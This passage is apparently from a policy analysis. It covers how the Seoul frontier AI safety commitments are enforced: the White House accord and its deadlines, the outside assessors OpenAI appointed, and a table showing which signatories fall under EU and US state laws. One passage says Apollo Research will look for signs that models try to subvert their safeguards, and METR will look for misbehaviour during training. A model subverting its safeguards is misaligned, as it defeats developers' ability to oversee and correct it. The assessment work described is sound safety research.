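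Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but her description of the gap is correct.

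*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step". One argument for leaving the details to companies is that a government's list of technical safeguards could soon be out of date. British ministers made this argument about legislation in 2024. But it does not explain why the accord doesn't mention conflicts of interest, which accountants have had rules on for decades.

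### What has followed the accord

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Members of the group met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance with the accord.

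The White House called six companies to a meeting about an earlier promise and set a date for each unfinished part. The hosts in Paris did not do this for the twenty companies in the Seoul commitments. The White House dates are voluntary and the companies' own directors will review compliance, but anyone will be able to ask in January whether NVIDIA has hired an auditor.

The best-documented appointments so far are OpenAI's. On the day California sued, it named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and said that their work would support its commitments under the accord:

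- Apollo Research will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their safeguards, and assess whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It may also assess the company's monitoring, if the two agree on the scope.
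- Transluce will spend about six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as the company intends.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is substantial access by the standards of 2024. These resources are technical evidence, the deepest of the four layers that Homewood and colleagues used for a compliance review. Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

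The access still falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company may withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo can interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. They may bear a grudge, but they had also worked closely on an earlier outside investigation.

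None of the four assessments is a compliance review. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest to such a check is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which will consider how test results inform decisions to release a model. The assessors may well find more important problems than a compliance reviewer would. But two and a half years after Seoul, there is still no published answer to whether any signatory does what its framework requires.

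### Which instrument covers which signatory

The table applies the size limits to the twenty signatories. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used for training, so "likely" is an estimate, used for developers whose leading models are almost certainly above the limit. The second column shows who had signed the Code of Practice by August 2025, when the Commission published its list. The duties in the third column apply whether or not a company has signed. The table omits Illinois because its audits do not start until 2028.

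| Signatories | Signed the EU Code | EU duties for systemic risk | California and New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | yes | likely | likely | yes |
| xAI | safety chapter only | likely | likely | yes |
| Meta | refused | likely | likely | yes |
| NVIDIA | no | if its model is large enough | if its model is large enough | yes |
| Amazon, IBM, Microsoft | yes | if their models are large enough | if their models are large enough | no |
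| Mistral AI | yes | likely | if its model and revenue are large enough | no |
| Cohere | yes | if its model is large enough | if its model and revenue are large enough | no |
| Naver, Samsung | no | if they offer a large enough model in the EU | if their models are large enough | no |
| 01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | no | if they offer a large enough model in the EU | if their models and revenue are large enough | no |

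Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three that had frameworks before Seoul, are likely to be covered by everything in the table. Meta and xAI are probably also subject to the EU duties and the state laws, and both signed the accord, but Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only its safety chapter. The fourteen signatories outside the accord include Microsoft and Amazon, both of which have the money to train very large models. Coverage depends less on location than on size because the EU and state laws do not exempt foreign developers, although an American state may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no business there.

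European law now provides some of the enforcement against Mistral that the Paris summit did not. The company missed the Seoul deadline without consequence, but it has signed the Code and sells its models in the EU, where the Commission can fine it. Zhipu might come under the same rules. It publishes its model weights, and letting people in Europe download them probably counts as offering the models there. It is harder to tell whether its models exceed 10²⁵ operations.

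### The companies that only Seoul reached

Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are outside the accord and had not signed the Code by August 2025. The Institute's best-known model, Falcon 180B, is also well below the legal thresholds for training compute. Released in 2023, it has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 4% of California's. Unless the Institute has since trained something much larger, none of these laws requires it to test for dangerous capabilities. In December 2025 it also had no safety framework against which a reviewer could compare its conduct.

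G42 has promised annual reviews, which it would commission itself. If the company skipped one or dropped the promise, no regulator named in the table would have a reason to object as long as its models stayed small. The Emirati government could ask questions in private but has announced no procedure for doing so.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing-power threshold to identify and reduce risks and report to the science ministry. Naver would have to meet these requirements at home if it built a large enough model. For now, the government has little role in checking whether Naver follows its published framework.

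A company in this position could pay for an outside check. Desai describes a new service that combines an accountant's examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. She also warns that assurance will leave gaps in the market if smaller firms cannot afford it. Customers might demand such a certificate, but they are more likely to worry about leaks of their own data than about biological weapons.

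### Did the laws make the pledges unnecessary?

The case that laws can substitute for enforcement of the Seoul commitments is strong for the leading developers. Californian law requires them to publish a framework, and a regulator can punish them for ignoring it. The laws concentrate on the most capable models because the dangers the Seoul commitments addressed come mainly from those models. A small developer that catches up by training a much larger model will cross the legal thresholds and acquire the duties, without having to be persuaded to sign. The laws also reach companies that never made the Seoul commitments, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which come under the EU's duties if they offer a large enough model there. On this view, the pledges served their purpose by covering the years before the laws took effect, as supporters such as Dan Hendrycks hoped.

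The opposing argument starts with the laws' use of computing power to measure models. This is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a given amount of training. If a company can build a model with the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 using fewer than 10²⁵ operations, it may not have to provide a risk assessment, though the Commission can also designate smaller models as systemic. The Seoul test was better in principle because it was based on what a model could do, but each company decided for itself whether its model counted as frontier AI.

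The laws are also a poor replacement for the commitments as a way to spread safety practices to more companies. A company below the limits has no legal reason to learn how to test for dangerous capabilities until it starts training a very large model, and by then it needs trained staff and working tests within months. The Seoul deadline led a few companies to prepare earlier, which the laws do not require. G42, for example, wrote thresholds and a testing plan before any of these laws obliged it to.

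The American laws also do not fully replace the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain too high. Under SB 53, a company must follow the framework it has published, but it can change the framework if it explains why, much as the Seoul text allowed. According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers had already weakened their promises to pause. In the EU, the Commission can have a model taken off the market. This is a firmer safeguard, but it usually applies after release.

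The laws have therefore replaced the Seoul commitments where the present danger is greatest, and added penalties that the commitments lacked, but they have not done so for companies such as the Technology Innovation Institute. This gap does little harm while those companies' models trail the leading ones, but the next developer to catch up may have had no practice at testing for severe risks.
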